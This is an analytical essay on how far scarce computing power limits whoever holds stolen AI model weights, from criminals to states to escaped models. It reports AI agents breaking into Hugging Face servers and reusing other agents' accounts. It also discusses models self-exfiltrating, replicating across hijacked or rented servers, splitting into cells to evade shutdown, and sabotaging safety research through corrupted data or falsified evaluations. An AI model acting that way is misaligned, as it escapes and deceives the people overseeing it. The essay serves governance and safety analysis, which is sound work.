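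Much safety research happens inside AI companies, where outsiders have little access. This protection isn't absolute, since OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face from outside. Outsiders' lack of information may matter more. OpenAI's agents misunderstood how the company scored them even though they were running on its own network. An outsider would find it even harder to know which experiments affect a decision about releasing a model. A model that the company uses for research is much better placed to do damage, because it can see the work and contribute to it. Outsiders could also attack by corrupting shared software, but every laboratory that installs the corrupted program gives someone another chance to notice.

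An attack that is discovered may also strengthen the defences. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused a stage of training on the latest models it meant to release and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. In late August, its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI also began to require that its more capable models' reasoning be monitored whenever they use tools in training or tests. An attacker who wanted less safety research would have achieved the opposite. But OpenAI was responding to the behaviour of its own models, and an attack by an unknown outsider might not prompt such a large change.

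A cheap attack can also take up a lot of time in a small field like safety research, even when it fails. When AISI discovered the Mythos 5 incident, it interrupted safety research by stopping all related tests and cutting off its staff's access to the most capable models. Three researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack. They used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI and still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

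### An estimate of the delay

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much time these attacks might cost the field:

expected delay = p × T × s

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, T is the number of working days until someone detects it, and s is the share of the field's work that depends on the target. The formula counts all affected work before detection as lost, which is pessimistic because researchers could usually save some of it.

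Every input in the table is an assumption. The detection time for software is short because the targets in the July incidents noticed within days. The times for data and findings are much longer because errors in them can look like ordinary results. The last column uses the 2025 count of 600 technical researchers.

| Target | Assumed chance of success | Assumed working days to detection | Assumed share of work affected | Expected delay in working days | Expected loss in person-days |
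|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher | 30% | 5 | 0.5% | 0.0075 | about 5 |
| Shared software | 5% | 10 | 30% | 0.15 | 90 |
| Test data | 5% | 125 | 10% | 0.63 | 375 |
| Published finding | 10% | 250 | 2% | 0.5 | 300 |

On these assumptions, each attempt delays the field by less than a day on average. A successful attack on test data would delay it by 12.5 working days, the equivalent of about thirty years of one person's work.

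A workstation could make six long attempts a month, or 72 a year. If all of them went after test data, their combined expected delay would be 45 working days. But most attempts would fail, and a failure can alert people. If each attempt has a 30% chance of exposing the whole campaign (another assumption), the attacker gets between three and four attempts on average before researchers are alerted. If the attacks then stop working, the expected delay is about two days. More chips would let the attacker make those attempts sooner, but would not increase the expected delay much.

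The precautions might then take up more of researchers' time than the attacks do. If every researcher spent an extra half-day a month checking software and data, each would lose six working days a year, though the checks would also catch some honest mistakes.

Time to detection is probably the most uncertain input, because nobody knows how long a well-hidden flaw would go unnoticed. If a flaw affected half the field's work and stayed hidden for two years, the expected delay would be 12.5 working days even if the attack had only a 5% chance of success.

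A falsified test might also persuade a developer to release a dangerous model, which could be far worse than losing a few weeks of research. But the false result would have to outweigh the developer's private tests and what its staff had seen while using the model, so the attacker would probably have to corrupt several sources of evidence without anyone noticing.

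## What scarce computing power rules out

Most of the attacks described so far need no more than one server. The best argument for relying on chip limits is that some other uses of a stolen model need more computing power than that.

### Ord's argument about running costs

Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that stolen weights would lose value if developers improved their models mainly by spending more computation on each answer. He wrote soon after OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers, when reports suggested that larger training runs were bringing only modest gains. If that continued, a thief would avoid the cost of training, which was falling about fourfold a year for a model of fixed ability, but would still have to pay for the computation used for each answer.

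Ord's appendix gives the computation that a model uses over its lifetime as roughly

total computation = N × D + post-training + d × N × I

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training data, d the number of questions the model answers and I the number of tokens per answer. A thief avoids everything except the last term. If the developer improves the model by raising I a hundredfold, each answer costs a hundred times as much, and the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks.

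To compare the two ways of improving a model, Ord uses a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Raising inference compute by one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) should improve performance about as much as raising training compute by 0.7 orders of magnitude. A model trained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute should therefore perform about as well as one trained with nearly 10²⁷, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. Earlier studies had put the 0.7 figure between 0.5 and 1, and the gains often stop after a few orders of magnitude.

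Ord's formula also shows that the argument hardly applies to a thief with few chips. For a model like GPT-4, Ord takes D to be about 10¹³ tokens, so running the model uses more computing power than training it only after it has generated about that many. At the speeds given earlier, a server would need about 210 years to generate 10¹³ tokens, and a small cluster about 17. The formula leaves out constant factors, but a thief with either would clearly save far more computing power by not having to train the model than they would ever use running it. Ord's claim is about thieves who want to use the model at something like its developer's scale.

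The rule of thumb even suggests that stolen weights are more useful to someone short of chips. If the best free model had a tenth of the stolen model's training, it would need about 27 times as much inference to match it (10 to the power of 1/0.7). Someone with plenty of chips could run that much inference, but someone with one server would get much better results from the stolen weights.

Later that year, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) softened the claim, saying that the shift to inference would only "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights. The revised version adds that the shift might increase some kinds of misuse. A thief who wants very good answers to a few questions, for example about chemical or biological weapons, can run a lot of inference on each, so more models become good enough to be worth stealing.

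### How models have improved since

Ord's best evidence in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* is a comparison of a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the model it was probably trained from. The comparison separates the gain at a fixed answer length from the gain due to longer answers. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the reasoning model scored 34 percentage points higher, and 28 of those points came from longer answers. Across three tests, longer answers accounted for between 63% and 92% of the gain. The comparison covers only one pair of models on short questions, and Ord notes that outsiders can't easily repeat it for later generations.

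Extra training of the kind that produces reasoning models also doesn't seem to be an easy substitute for more inference. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference takes about 10,000 times as much of this training.

Models also now use far more tokens per task, but each unit of work doesn't necessarily cost more. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models now do longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. Inference scaling in the sense that matters to Ord would raise the cost relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 did not come from that kind of scaling, but its graphs illustrate the idea with invented data.

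Measurements in AISI's *More compute, more capability* mostly support Redwood. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, the fewest tokens any model used to succeed grew in proportion to the time a skilled person would need raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A task ten times as long therefore took between five and ten times as many tokens, so the number of tokens per hour of human work stayed level or fell. However, AISI's round figures, taken literally, imply steeper growth: thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's.

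Better weights have also reduced the inference needed for a given result, as the falling cost of beating AISI's hardened cyber range showed. Ord's scenario, in which training stands still while inference grows, doesn't describe that progress well. The scenario looked more plausible in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that GPT-5 had used less pre-training computation than its predecessor, though researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, expected GPT-6 to use more again.

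Ord was right that inference has become more important, but this has also made good weights more valuable, because newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones do. AISI estimates that raising a frontier model's budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens extends the hacking tasks it can reliably do from those that take a human about 2 hours to those that take about 14. A workstation can process 50 million tokens in two or three days. A recent model used a billion tokens to rebuild an existing program, a job that would have taken an engineer weeks. A billion tokens would take a workstation about seven weeks and a server two or three days. The growth of inference therefore limits a workstation on long projects, but limits the larger levels of computing power mainly in how many projects they can run at once.

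### How many agents each side can run

A server with eight H200 GPUs can run about 117 parallel agents on a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a small cluster can run about 1,400, as long as the agents' histories are short. The leading developers have far more hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, an older NVIDIA GPU, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. It puts Google DeepMind at 1.58 million and Anthropic at 1.19 million.

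Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts chips by how many 8-bit operations they can do per second, which makes an H200 equal to an H100. By that measure, OpenAI therefore had as much computing power as 18,000 small clusters. The gap in how many agents each could run is probably wider now. OpenAI's spending on computing is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Newer chips are also better at running agents than their 8-bit speed suggests. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity for such work grew much faster than its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic, which grew 2.6-fold.

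OpenAI used about half of its computing power to serve its products in 2025. At V4 Pro's rate of 117 agents per eight GPUs, that half could run about 13 million agents. In a separate, speculative calculation, Epoch AI estimated that the company's hardware could support about 7 million "digital workers", with a range of 400,000 to around 300 million.

The best models probably need many more chips per agent than V4 Pro. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that all the AI chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents on V4 Pro. With the most capable models, the same chips could match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, which would take 33 million to 167 million agents running nonstop. By these estimates, one agent on a top model needs as much hardware as 11 to 57 agents on V4 Pro. The table applies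 the same ratio to the other rows, though a top model might not fit on one server at all.

| Hardware | Agents on a model like V4 Pro | Agents on a top model |
|---|---|---|
| One server | 117 | 2–10 |
| Small cluster | 1,400 | 25–120 |
| Half of OpenAI's computing power, end of 2025 | 13 million | 0.2–1.1 million |
| All AI chips produced 2025–2027 | 1.9 billion | 33–167 million |

### Four activities out of reach

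Some projects need too much computing power for a small cluster to finish them in any useful time. The estimates below assume that each H200 runs at 40% of its maximum speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second.

| Activity | GPUs needed | What a small cluster could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in nine months | 27,000 | Train one with 1/280 of the computation |
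| Do AI research at OpenAI's pace | 870,000 | Run one medium-sized experiment every 11 weeks |
| Serve 10 million people | 9,000 | Serve about 110,000 |
| Break into 5,000 hard targets in a week | 9,000 | Break into about 55 |

All four fail at every level of restriction, the small cluster included.

**Training a successor.** The largest training run whose size Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A small cluster would need about 208 years to do that many, and a server would need about 2,500. The computing used to train frontier language models has also grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are inefficient, because a developer who started later would have better chips and methods. In nine months, the small cluster could do 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of the EU AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold for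 presuming that a model poses systemic risk.

A thief can build on the stolen model instead of starting from nothing. The same cluster could train the 1-trillion-parameter model on another billion tokens in little more than an hour. That much training is plenty to remove refusals or add specialist knowledge, but probably far too little to produce a new frontier model. Ord reports that Grok 4's reinforcement learning alone took about 10²⁶ operations, and even that seems to have improved the model only modestly.

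The holder might be able to improve the model with less computing power by letting it reason for a long time, training a copy to give the same answers without the reasoning, and repeating the process. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go far better than any human this way. But Ord noted in October 2025 that no laboratory had visibly made the method work for language models, and each round takes a lot of inference, which a small holder lacks the computing power to run.

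Scarce computing power rules out research that needs many large experiments. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used most of its research computing power in 2024 for work other than final training runs, and it sees the same pattern at other companies. A small cluster would need 76 days to run an experiment with a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4, so it could run fewer than five a year. The half of OpenAI's computing power that goes to research, about 870,000 GPUs, could run about 120 a day. The holder of a small cluster could still do useful research on small models, where experiments need little computation, but would learn little about how methods behave at full size.

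Scarce computing power rules out serving a whole population. The other half of OpenAI's computing power served around a billion users, or about 1,150 per GPU. At that rate, one server could support a private service for perhaps 9,000 people, enough for a criminal organisation or a ministry. A workstation could serve only a handful of people at a time.

Monitoring a population's messages takes less computation than replying to them, because a model needs much less computation to read text than to write it. A small cluster that only read messages could process about 66 billion new tokens a day with the example model. At 5,000 tokens of messages per person per day, that would cover about 13 million people. Even computing power this scarce therefore does not reliably rule out mass surveillance of text, although the state would still have to collect the messages, and a smaller free model would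 probably do the job with less computation.

An attacker with little computing power would be too slow to break into thousands of well-defended networks. Suppose one attempt takes a billion tokens and succeeds one time in ten. Each success then takes 10 billion tokens on average, and 5,000 successes take 50 trillion. That would occupy a small cluster for about 21 months, or one server for 21 years. Long before then, the first few victims could report what happened, and others could patch the flaws and look for the same intruder.

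The estimate assumes that every target needs separate work. Chip limits can rule out thousands of intrusions in that case, but not when the same attack works on many targets. If 5,000 companies run the same flawed program, the attacker has to find a way into it only once, and each further intrusion takes very little computing power.

### Competing with better-equipped defenders

Someone with a stolen model and few chips also faces opponents who run the same model, or a better one, on far more chips. The developer still has the original and usually a newer version in training. Banerjee expects that if a thief tried to sell access, the developer could respond by releasing its best model. A thief with few chips should be at a similar disadvantage wherever success depends on being ahead of others, as in trading, getting past automated fraud filters or finding software flaws first.

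For software flaws, a simple model shows how large the disadvantage is. Let an attacker and the defenders search the same program at random, with computing power a and d, and suppose the defenders fix every flaw as soon as they find it. The chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw first is

a ÷ (a + d)

If the defenders use 10,000 GPUs and the attacker has a small cluster of 96, the attacker finds slightly less than 1% of flaws first. An attacker with one server finds 0.08% first. A stolen model would give its holder a great advantage over defenders with no AI, but very little over defenders this well equipped.

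The usual reply is that an attacker needs only one opening, while defenders have to close all of them. In the same model, if a program has 500 flaws and any of them would let the attacker in, an attacker with a small cluster finds an average of between four and five before the defenders do, and has a 99% chance of finding at least one. With a single server, the chance is about 33%. If the program has only 50 flaws, the chances fall to 38% with the cluster and 4% with the server. Defenders' greater computing power therefore protects software with few flaws much better than software with many, and limiting the attacker's chips makes the most difference for software between those extremes.

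Real defenders can't fix a flaw everywhere at once, and publishing a fix can help the attacker. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 worked backwards from Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. The defenders had already done the computing-heavy work of finding the flaws, so the model only had to build the attacks before the updates arrived. An attacker who works this way benefits from the defenders' computing power instead of competing with it.

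Most of the world's chips aren't assigned to defend anyone. A hospital with no security agents gets no protection from the million GPUs a developer uses to train models and answer customers' questions. There may soon be enough hardware to protect more organisations. Running one top-model agent permanently for each of 10 million organisations would take between 6% and 30% of the capacity that Li and Bye project. Somebody would still have to install those agents, give them access to old systems and act on what they find.

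But a single alarm can be enough to expose an intruder. If each of 32 steps through a network carries a 2% chance of detection, the attacker has only about a 52% chance of finishing unnoticed. At 10% per step, that chance falls to about 3%. Defenders who watch their networks closely can therefore make attacks that need many steps much riskier, and having more chips doesn't reduce that risk.

The relative-advantage argument is therefore strong for activities where the model's holder must keep outperforming others, but weak for a single break-in. It doesn't apply to someone seeking weapons advice, because that person isn't competing to use the answers first.

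### States that want faster AI research

Chip limits most affect a state that steals a model to speed up its own AI research, because it has to catch up with and outperform developers who keep advancing. Such a state could use almost any number of chips, while a criminal group with one server usually runs short of access or ways to collect money before it runs short of computing power.

Running the agents is probably the smaller part of the problem. If a lagging state's main laboratory had 100,000 GPUs as fast as an H100 and used a tenth of them for research agents, the figures above imply that it could run between 2,600 and 13,000 agents on a top model, or about 146,000 on a model like V4 Pro. Few laboratories have nearly that many human researchers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* likewise projected that a leading company in late 2027 would need only 6% of its computing power to run a million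 copies of a very capable research model.

The agents' ideas still have to be tested, and that is where the shortage hurts. If a share e of research time goes on waiting for experiments, and the stolen model makes everything else m times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (e + (1 − e) ÷ m)

With m = 5 and half the time spent waiting, research goes 1.67 times as fast. In a laboratory so short of chips that it spends 80% of its time waiting, the same model makes research only 1.19 times as fast. A thief would therefore probably gain less than the fivefold speed-up in Banerjee's example, because the model's usefulness to the developer depends partly on the developer's chips.

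Evidence from inside the companies fits this, though it doesn't give a value for e. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers write code faster and run more experiments with agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than those measures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

The theft saves the state a large training run, which frees chips for experiments. At the assumed speed, a run the size of Grok 4's would occupy 90,000 GPUs for nearly three months. The leader's advantage in chips also doesn't translate fully into faster progress. Epoch AI argues that extra research effort adds little when nobody can divide the work and combine the results, which should hold back the leader more than a smaller rival.

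China is the obvious case, and it is nowhere near the three levels of restriction used here. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. Epoch AI reports that one of China's largest data centres, run by Huawei at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. A country with a tenth of the world's chips can run a stolen model for any spy agency or weapons programme that wants it. But it can't easily give thousands of AI researchers as many experiments as their American counterparts get, and each further chip it loses slows them a little more. A limit would hardly affect a criminal group until the group could no longer keep a single server.

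## How a holder gets more computing power, and the controls against it

The estimates so far are based on a fixed number of chips for each holder, but a holder can try to get more. Someone with a workstation could rent a server, and someone with one server could try to build up to twelve. Chip limits are a second barrier, after the secrecy of the weights, only if such attempts usually fail.

### Routes to more chips

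The simplest way to get more computing power is to rent it. At the earlier price of $3 per GPU per hour, a server with eight B300s costs $576 a day. In 2024 Hjalmar Wijk of METR wrote that he could buy or rent GPUs, including the H100s used in data centres, from many places with "extremely minimal" checks on customers. Another participant in the same discussion had just rented three servers with eight H100s each without going through any check. Both reports are more than two years old, and providers may have become stricter since. The control against this is to require providers to identify their customers, so that they can turn some away and help the police trace others.

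A criminal may use somebody else's cloud account instead. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described thieves who used stolen logins to run hosted AI models, and estimated that a victim's bill could exceed $46,000 a day, enough to rent about 80 servers. Someone with stolen weights would find this harder, because they need an account that can start large GPU servers, and cloud companies usually limit how many of these servers a customer can have. The main control is spending limits and alerts, and the account's owner still gets the bill if they fail.

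A holder can also avoid renting computing power by taking over other people's machines. OpenAI's agents briefly took over 41 of Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. Researchers have built a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, around small open-weight models. It installs a new copy of the model on machines that can run one. On other machines, it relies on the copy it came from.

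Ordinary computers are poorly suited to running anything larger. At 4 bits per parameter, the 1-trillion-parameter example takes up 500 GB, so the holder would have to split it across 32 home computers with 16 GB of memory each. With a delay of 50 milliseconds between machines, every token would spend 1.6 seconds in transit. If each computer is online 95% of the time, all 32 are online together only 19% of the time. Spare machines would help, but the holder would have to take those over too.

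Data-centre servers don't have these problems, but their owners have good reason to watch them. In *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, Goedecke supposes that Claude Mythos needs 20 or 30 B300s, and argues that somebody would notice if a model took over hardware worth millions of dollars. The controls are ordinary computer security and owners who check what their machines are doing.

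Smuggling matters mainly to holders in countries that can't buy the best chips legally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, enough for more than 1,400 small clusters. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice said it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Export rules and checks on where chips end up are meant to stop this trade, but the eight chips that a criminal group needs would be very hard to spot among so many.

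Publishing the weights is the most unusual route, because other people then supply the chips. Companies that host open-weight models rush to offer each strong new one, and Goedecke writes that such models can attract tens of millions of users. The holder could present a stolen model as the work of an unknown laboratory. Its real developer would probably recognise it soon but couldn't recall the files. If the United States banned hosting it, somebody elsewhere would host it. If one copy does need 20 to 30 B300s, renting them would cost $1,440 to $2,160 a day, which the hosts and their customers would pay.

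A thief who publishes the weights loses their resale value and has no say over what other people's copies do. Goedecke, who writes mostly about a model that publishes itself, grants that the escaped copies wouldn't remember the escape and might not share a goal. So publication greatly increases the computing power that runs the model, but the thief gets only the share they pay for as a customer. The larger effect is that everyone else gets the model too. Hosts could slow its spread by checking where a new model came from before offering it, but that wouldn't remove it from the machines of people who had already downloaded it.

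### When expansion pays for itself

A state can run its servers at a loss. A criminal group or an escaped model without a sponsor has to make each server pay. Let v be the income from one server per day, r its rent, q the chance on any day that somebody shuts it down, and K the cost of replacing it, including prepaid rent and the work of setting up. The holder can expand only if

v > r + q × K

If the holder spends all the profit on new servers, and each of those also costs K to start, the number of servers grows every day by the fraction

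(v − r) ÷ K − q

Suppose a server earns $700 a day, rents for $576 a day, and costs $6,000 to start or replace. The rent is a real price, and the other two figures are assumptions.

| Chance of shutdown per day | Average life of a server | Profit per server per day | Number of servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 days | $64 | doubles in about 65 days |
| 2% | 50 days | $4 | hardly changes |
| 5% | 20 days | −$176 | halves in about 24 days |

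The result reverses at a daily shutdown rate of just over 2%, when the average server lasts 48 days. Defenders therefore only have to catch servers somewhat faster than the profits can replace them.

Hijacked servers cost no rent, so a holder can lose them much faster than rented ones and still break even. With the other figures unchanged, the break-even shutdown rate is nearly 12% a day, which means a server lasts about nine days on average. Hugging Face cut off its attackers in about three days. At that speed, hijacking would lose money too, but a hospital or a small university might take much longer to notice an intrusion.

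The income figure is the least certain. One check is how much the server could earn by selling honest work. A busy server can complete 54 to 65 of the 100-million-token runs described earlier per day. If customers paid the $1.19 that AISI paid for such a run with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the server would earn at most $77 a day, less than a seventh of its rent. At the $85 that AISI paid for Claude Opus, it would earn at least $4,600. To earn $700 a day, it would have to charge $11 to $13 per run. Selling honest work is therefore profitable only while the stolen model is clearly better than the free ones, and only if customers will buy from a seller they can't identify.

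Crime pays less regularly but sometimes far more. The $46 million that criminals took from Ubiquiti in 2015 would rent a server for more than 200 years, or the small cluster for 18. A holder with one success like that would not need a steady profit, provided they could access the money and find someone who would accept it as payment for chips.

### The 2024 exchange on autonomous replication

In 2024, AI researchers on the forum LessWrong discussed autonomous replication, in which models copy themselves to new machines, earn money and pay for their own computing. Among other things, they disagreed about whether anyone would take that money.

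The sceptic was Richard Ngo, who has since left OpenAI. Another participant had suggested that such models would have more skilled labour than any human organisation. Ngo replied, in *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, that the more labour they have, the easier they are to detect and shut down. He agreed that it would be hard to stop them from committing crimes, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them from "paying for compute".

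Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted the second claim. He pointed out that blocking payment would mean stopping people from buying or renting ordinary servers with eight H100s. A hypothetical model of 5 TB at 4 bits per parameter would need eight to twelve of those servers, and he thought normal data-centre networking might be enough to connect them.

Wijk had worked out a similar case, with a model of about 10 TB spread over 20 servers that pass on roughly 32 kB for every token. A link that carries 1 GB per second could handle at most 30,000 tokens per second, which he halved to 15,000 to be realistic. He called the arrangement borderline and warned that the link could become a much tighter limit for other models or chips. But 15,000 tokens per second is about 1.3 billion a day, so a holder who can rent only standard servers could still combine them to run a very large model.

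Wijk thought that shutting down every rogue operation "might be quite tough", even with a concerted effort. An escaped model with money would have to get GPUs, house them and avoid the police. He saw no great difficulty in getting and housing the GPUs, because untracked ones are spread around the world, some countries would probably adopt laxer rules than others, and a server that only runs a model doesn't draw enough power to stand out. To avoid the police, the model could divide itself into dozens or hundreds of separate cells. Governments have found it very hard to eliminate insurgent groups and hacker networks completely, even with a lot of resources.

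He did not expect rogue models to get as much as 5% of the world's GPUs or to compete with a well-equipped company, and he thought their position would worsen as the world took more care over who received new chips. He also thought a model would need further abilities, or far more resources, to do significant damage.

So Ngo and Wijk disagree less than they seem to, because Ngo is mostly discussing large operations and Wijk is discussing whether any small one survives. Suppose an escaped model runs 50 cells of one server each, and the authorities have a 95% chance of finding each cell. On average they find all but two or three, which prevents the operation from becoming large. But the chance that they find all 50 is only about 8%.

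That calculation assumes that finding one cell doesn't help investigators find the next. This assumption is the weakest part of Wijk's case, because all the cells run the same model and may well make the same choices. In AISI's July test, later agents found and used an earlier agent's accounts. An investigator who learned one cell's habits might likewise predict how the others behave.

The growth condition gives a rough number for Ngo's point about size. Suppose each server a holder adds raises the daily chance of shutdown for all the servers by 0.2 percentage points. In the example above, growth then stops at about ten servers, close to the size of the small cluster. If investigators become twice as good, growth stops at five. A holder who could keep several groups of servers separate might grow each one to this limit, so the total depends on how well the separation holds.

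An *AI 2027* co-author has estimated how much hardware a single escaped copy would need. In that scenario of AI development, the leading company has about 15% of the world's AI computing power and could run roughly a million copies of its model, Agent-2. Each copy therefore uses roughly one ten-millionth of the world's AI chips. If the world had 100 million chips as fast as an H100, each copy would need ten to fifteen of them, or one to two servers.

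The author concluded that Agent-2 couldn't run on a personal computer but that many servers could host it, probably including some academic clusters and hobby projects. Agent-2 could try to break into all of them, which would sometimes get it caught, or try only the least secure 0.1%.

This may understate what a single copy needs. The company's million copies share loaded weights, so each one's share of the chips is smaller than the hardware needed to run even one copy. For example, one agent on DeepSeek V4 Pro uses less than a hundredth of a server's capacity, but it can't run on a hundredth of a server. So there are probably fewer possible hosts than the ratio suggests, though still far too many for anyone to inspect them all.

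### Which controls reach a single server

Most chip controls are aimed at countries that want thousands of chips or at companies that train new models.

| Control | What it can stop | Whether it reaches one server |
|---|---|---|
| Export rules | Sales of advanced chips to restricted countries and buyers | Only if the server is bound for one of them |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Rentals to people the provider would refuse | Yes, if the provider checks small customers |
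| Location verification | Moving chips secretly to another country | Yes, but it shows only where the chips are |
| Expiring chip licences (proposed) | Use of any chip whose licence has lapsed | Yes, if the chips have the mechanism |
| Ban on more than eight unmonitored H100s (proposed) | Private clusters | No |
| Emergency shutdown | Known rogue copies | Yes, once someone has found them |

The United States has required licences for sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 it relaxed its licensing policy for the H200 chip from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The rules can still matter a great deal to a state that wants 100,000 chips, but they don't stop a criminal from buying or renting eight in a country where the sale is legal.

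Customer checks are better suited to controlling small holders. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. Two years later, the proposal still wasn't a binding rule. The identity checks would cover even a foreign customer renting a single server, but providers wouldn't have to report someone who only runs a stolen model, because the reporting duty covers only the training of large models. Even a provider that knows its customer's name doesn't normally know which model the customer is running.

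In location verification, a trusted computer sends a chip a request that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Several such measurements can show which country it is in. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software for this, which customers could choose to install. The method could expose a smuggled server, but it would not detect a stolen model running on a legally owned one.

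Some researchers want chips that a regulator can switch off. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a proposal to add a small extra processor that holds a cryptographic licence, which the regulator might have to renew periodically. Without a valid licence, the chip would no longer work fully. The regulator could therefore restrict a single server anywhere, as long as it knew which licence to withdraw. The researchers accept that not all of their suggestions are feasible or free of drawbacks. Chips already in use lack the extra processor, and a holder who only wants to run a model can manage with old chips.

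A much stricter proposal appears in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for halting the development of superhuman AI. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals* suggests making it illegal to own more than about eight H100s without monitoring. In the book's view, a limit set too low would keep a few people from carrying out interesting projects, while one set too high could kill everyone. The page estimates that nine H100s cost at least $270,000, so the ban would affect few private owners.

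But the limit is exactly the size of one server. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, which holds the 1-trillion-parameter example at 4 bits with some room for context. Someone with a stolen model of that size could run it without breaking the ownership rule. A model as large as Kimi K3, at about 1,560 GB, would need three such servers and exceed the limit. The proposal is meant to prevent people from training dangerous new models, so this gap doesn't defeat its purpose. But even a rule far stricter than today's would leave most of the attacks described earlier within reach.

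### Emergency plans

A model that tries to steal its own weights is easiest to stop before the copy leaves, because its developer can't pause a copy on somebody else's machine. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan, in which an AI system reads the reasoning of the company's agents and alerts staff when one seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. It eventually wants shutdowns for severe problems to be fully automatic. Anthropic is concentrating more on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage.

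Plans for responding after that point are less developed. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts the possible responses into three classes by severity. The mildest responses at most isolate systems in a single data centre. The next class includes shutting down computing clusters or whole cloud regions and cutting networks. The most severe includes turning off power and production, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for cases where humanity was about to lose control permanently.

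A holder with a dozen servers at several different hosts doesn't fit this scheme well. Isolating one building would miss most of the servers, and nobody would close a cloud region to remove the rest. Gruetzemacher warns that the middle group of measures works only if the model depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach. A capable model may have spread to machines that are hard to target, or left dormant copies that restart when the restrictions end. One suggestion from RAND is to send another AI to hunt for the copies, but Gruetzemacher thinks that AI would probably have to be as unconstrained as the one it was hunting.

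Responding quickly should help, because Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an escape when the model still depends on identifiable machines and has no backups elsewhere. But Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out how anyone would detect the escape, and it isn't clear who would decide to act. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers share more information, including by tracking computing resources, and that developers agree on escalation procedures and rehearse them.

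These plans are for models that nobody controls. When a criminal holds the copy, the police can use ordinary powers to seize the server or order its host to switch it off, which is easy with a single server once they know where it is. But the weights may survive, because they fit on a hard drive that can be kept somewhere else. The holder then has to find another server, and chip controls have a second chance to stop the holder from getting one.

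## How the danger of a stolen copy changes over time

A year after the theft, whoever holds the stolen weights still has the same model, and the same money buys more computing power to run it. But by then the holder's targets will have fixed some of their security flaws, and their defenders may be using newer models. Anyone may also be able to download an equally good model for free.

### Why AI keeps getting cheaper

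*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The article summarises an Epoch AI study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which tracked the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell unusually fast, from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That is a drop of about 725-fold, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate.

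The cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when that level is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for new abilities until competitors catch up. A thief never pays that premium and so gains nothing when it disappears. Splitting the trend into its causes helps show how much of it benefits someone with old weights.

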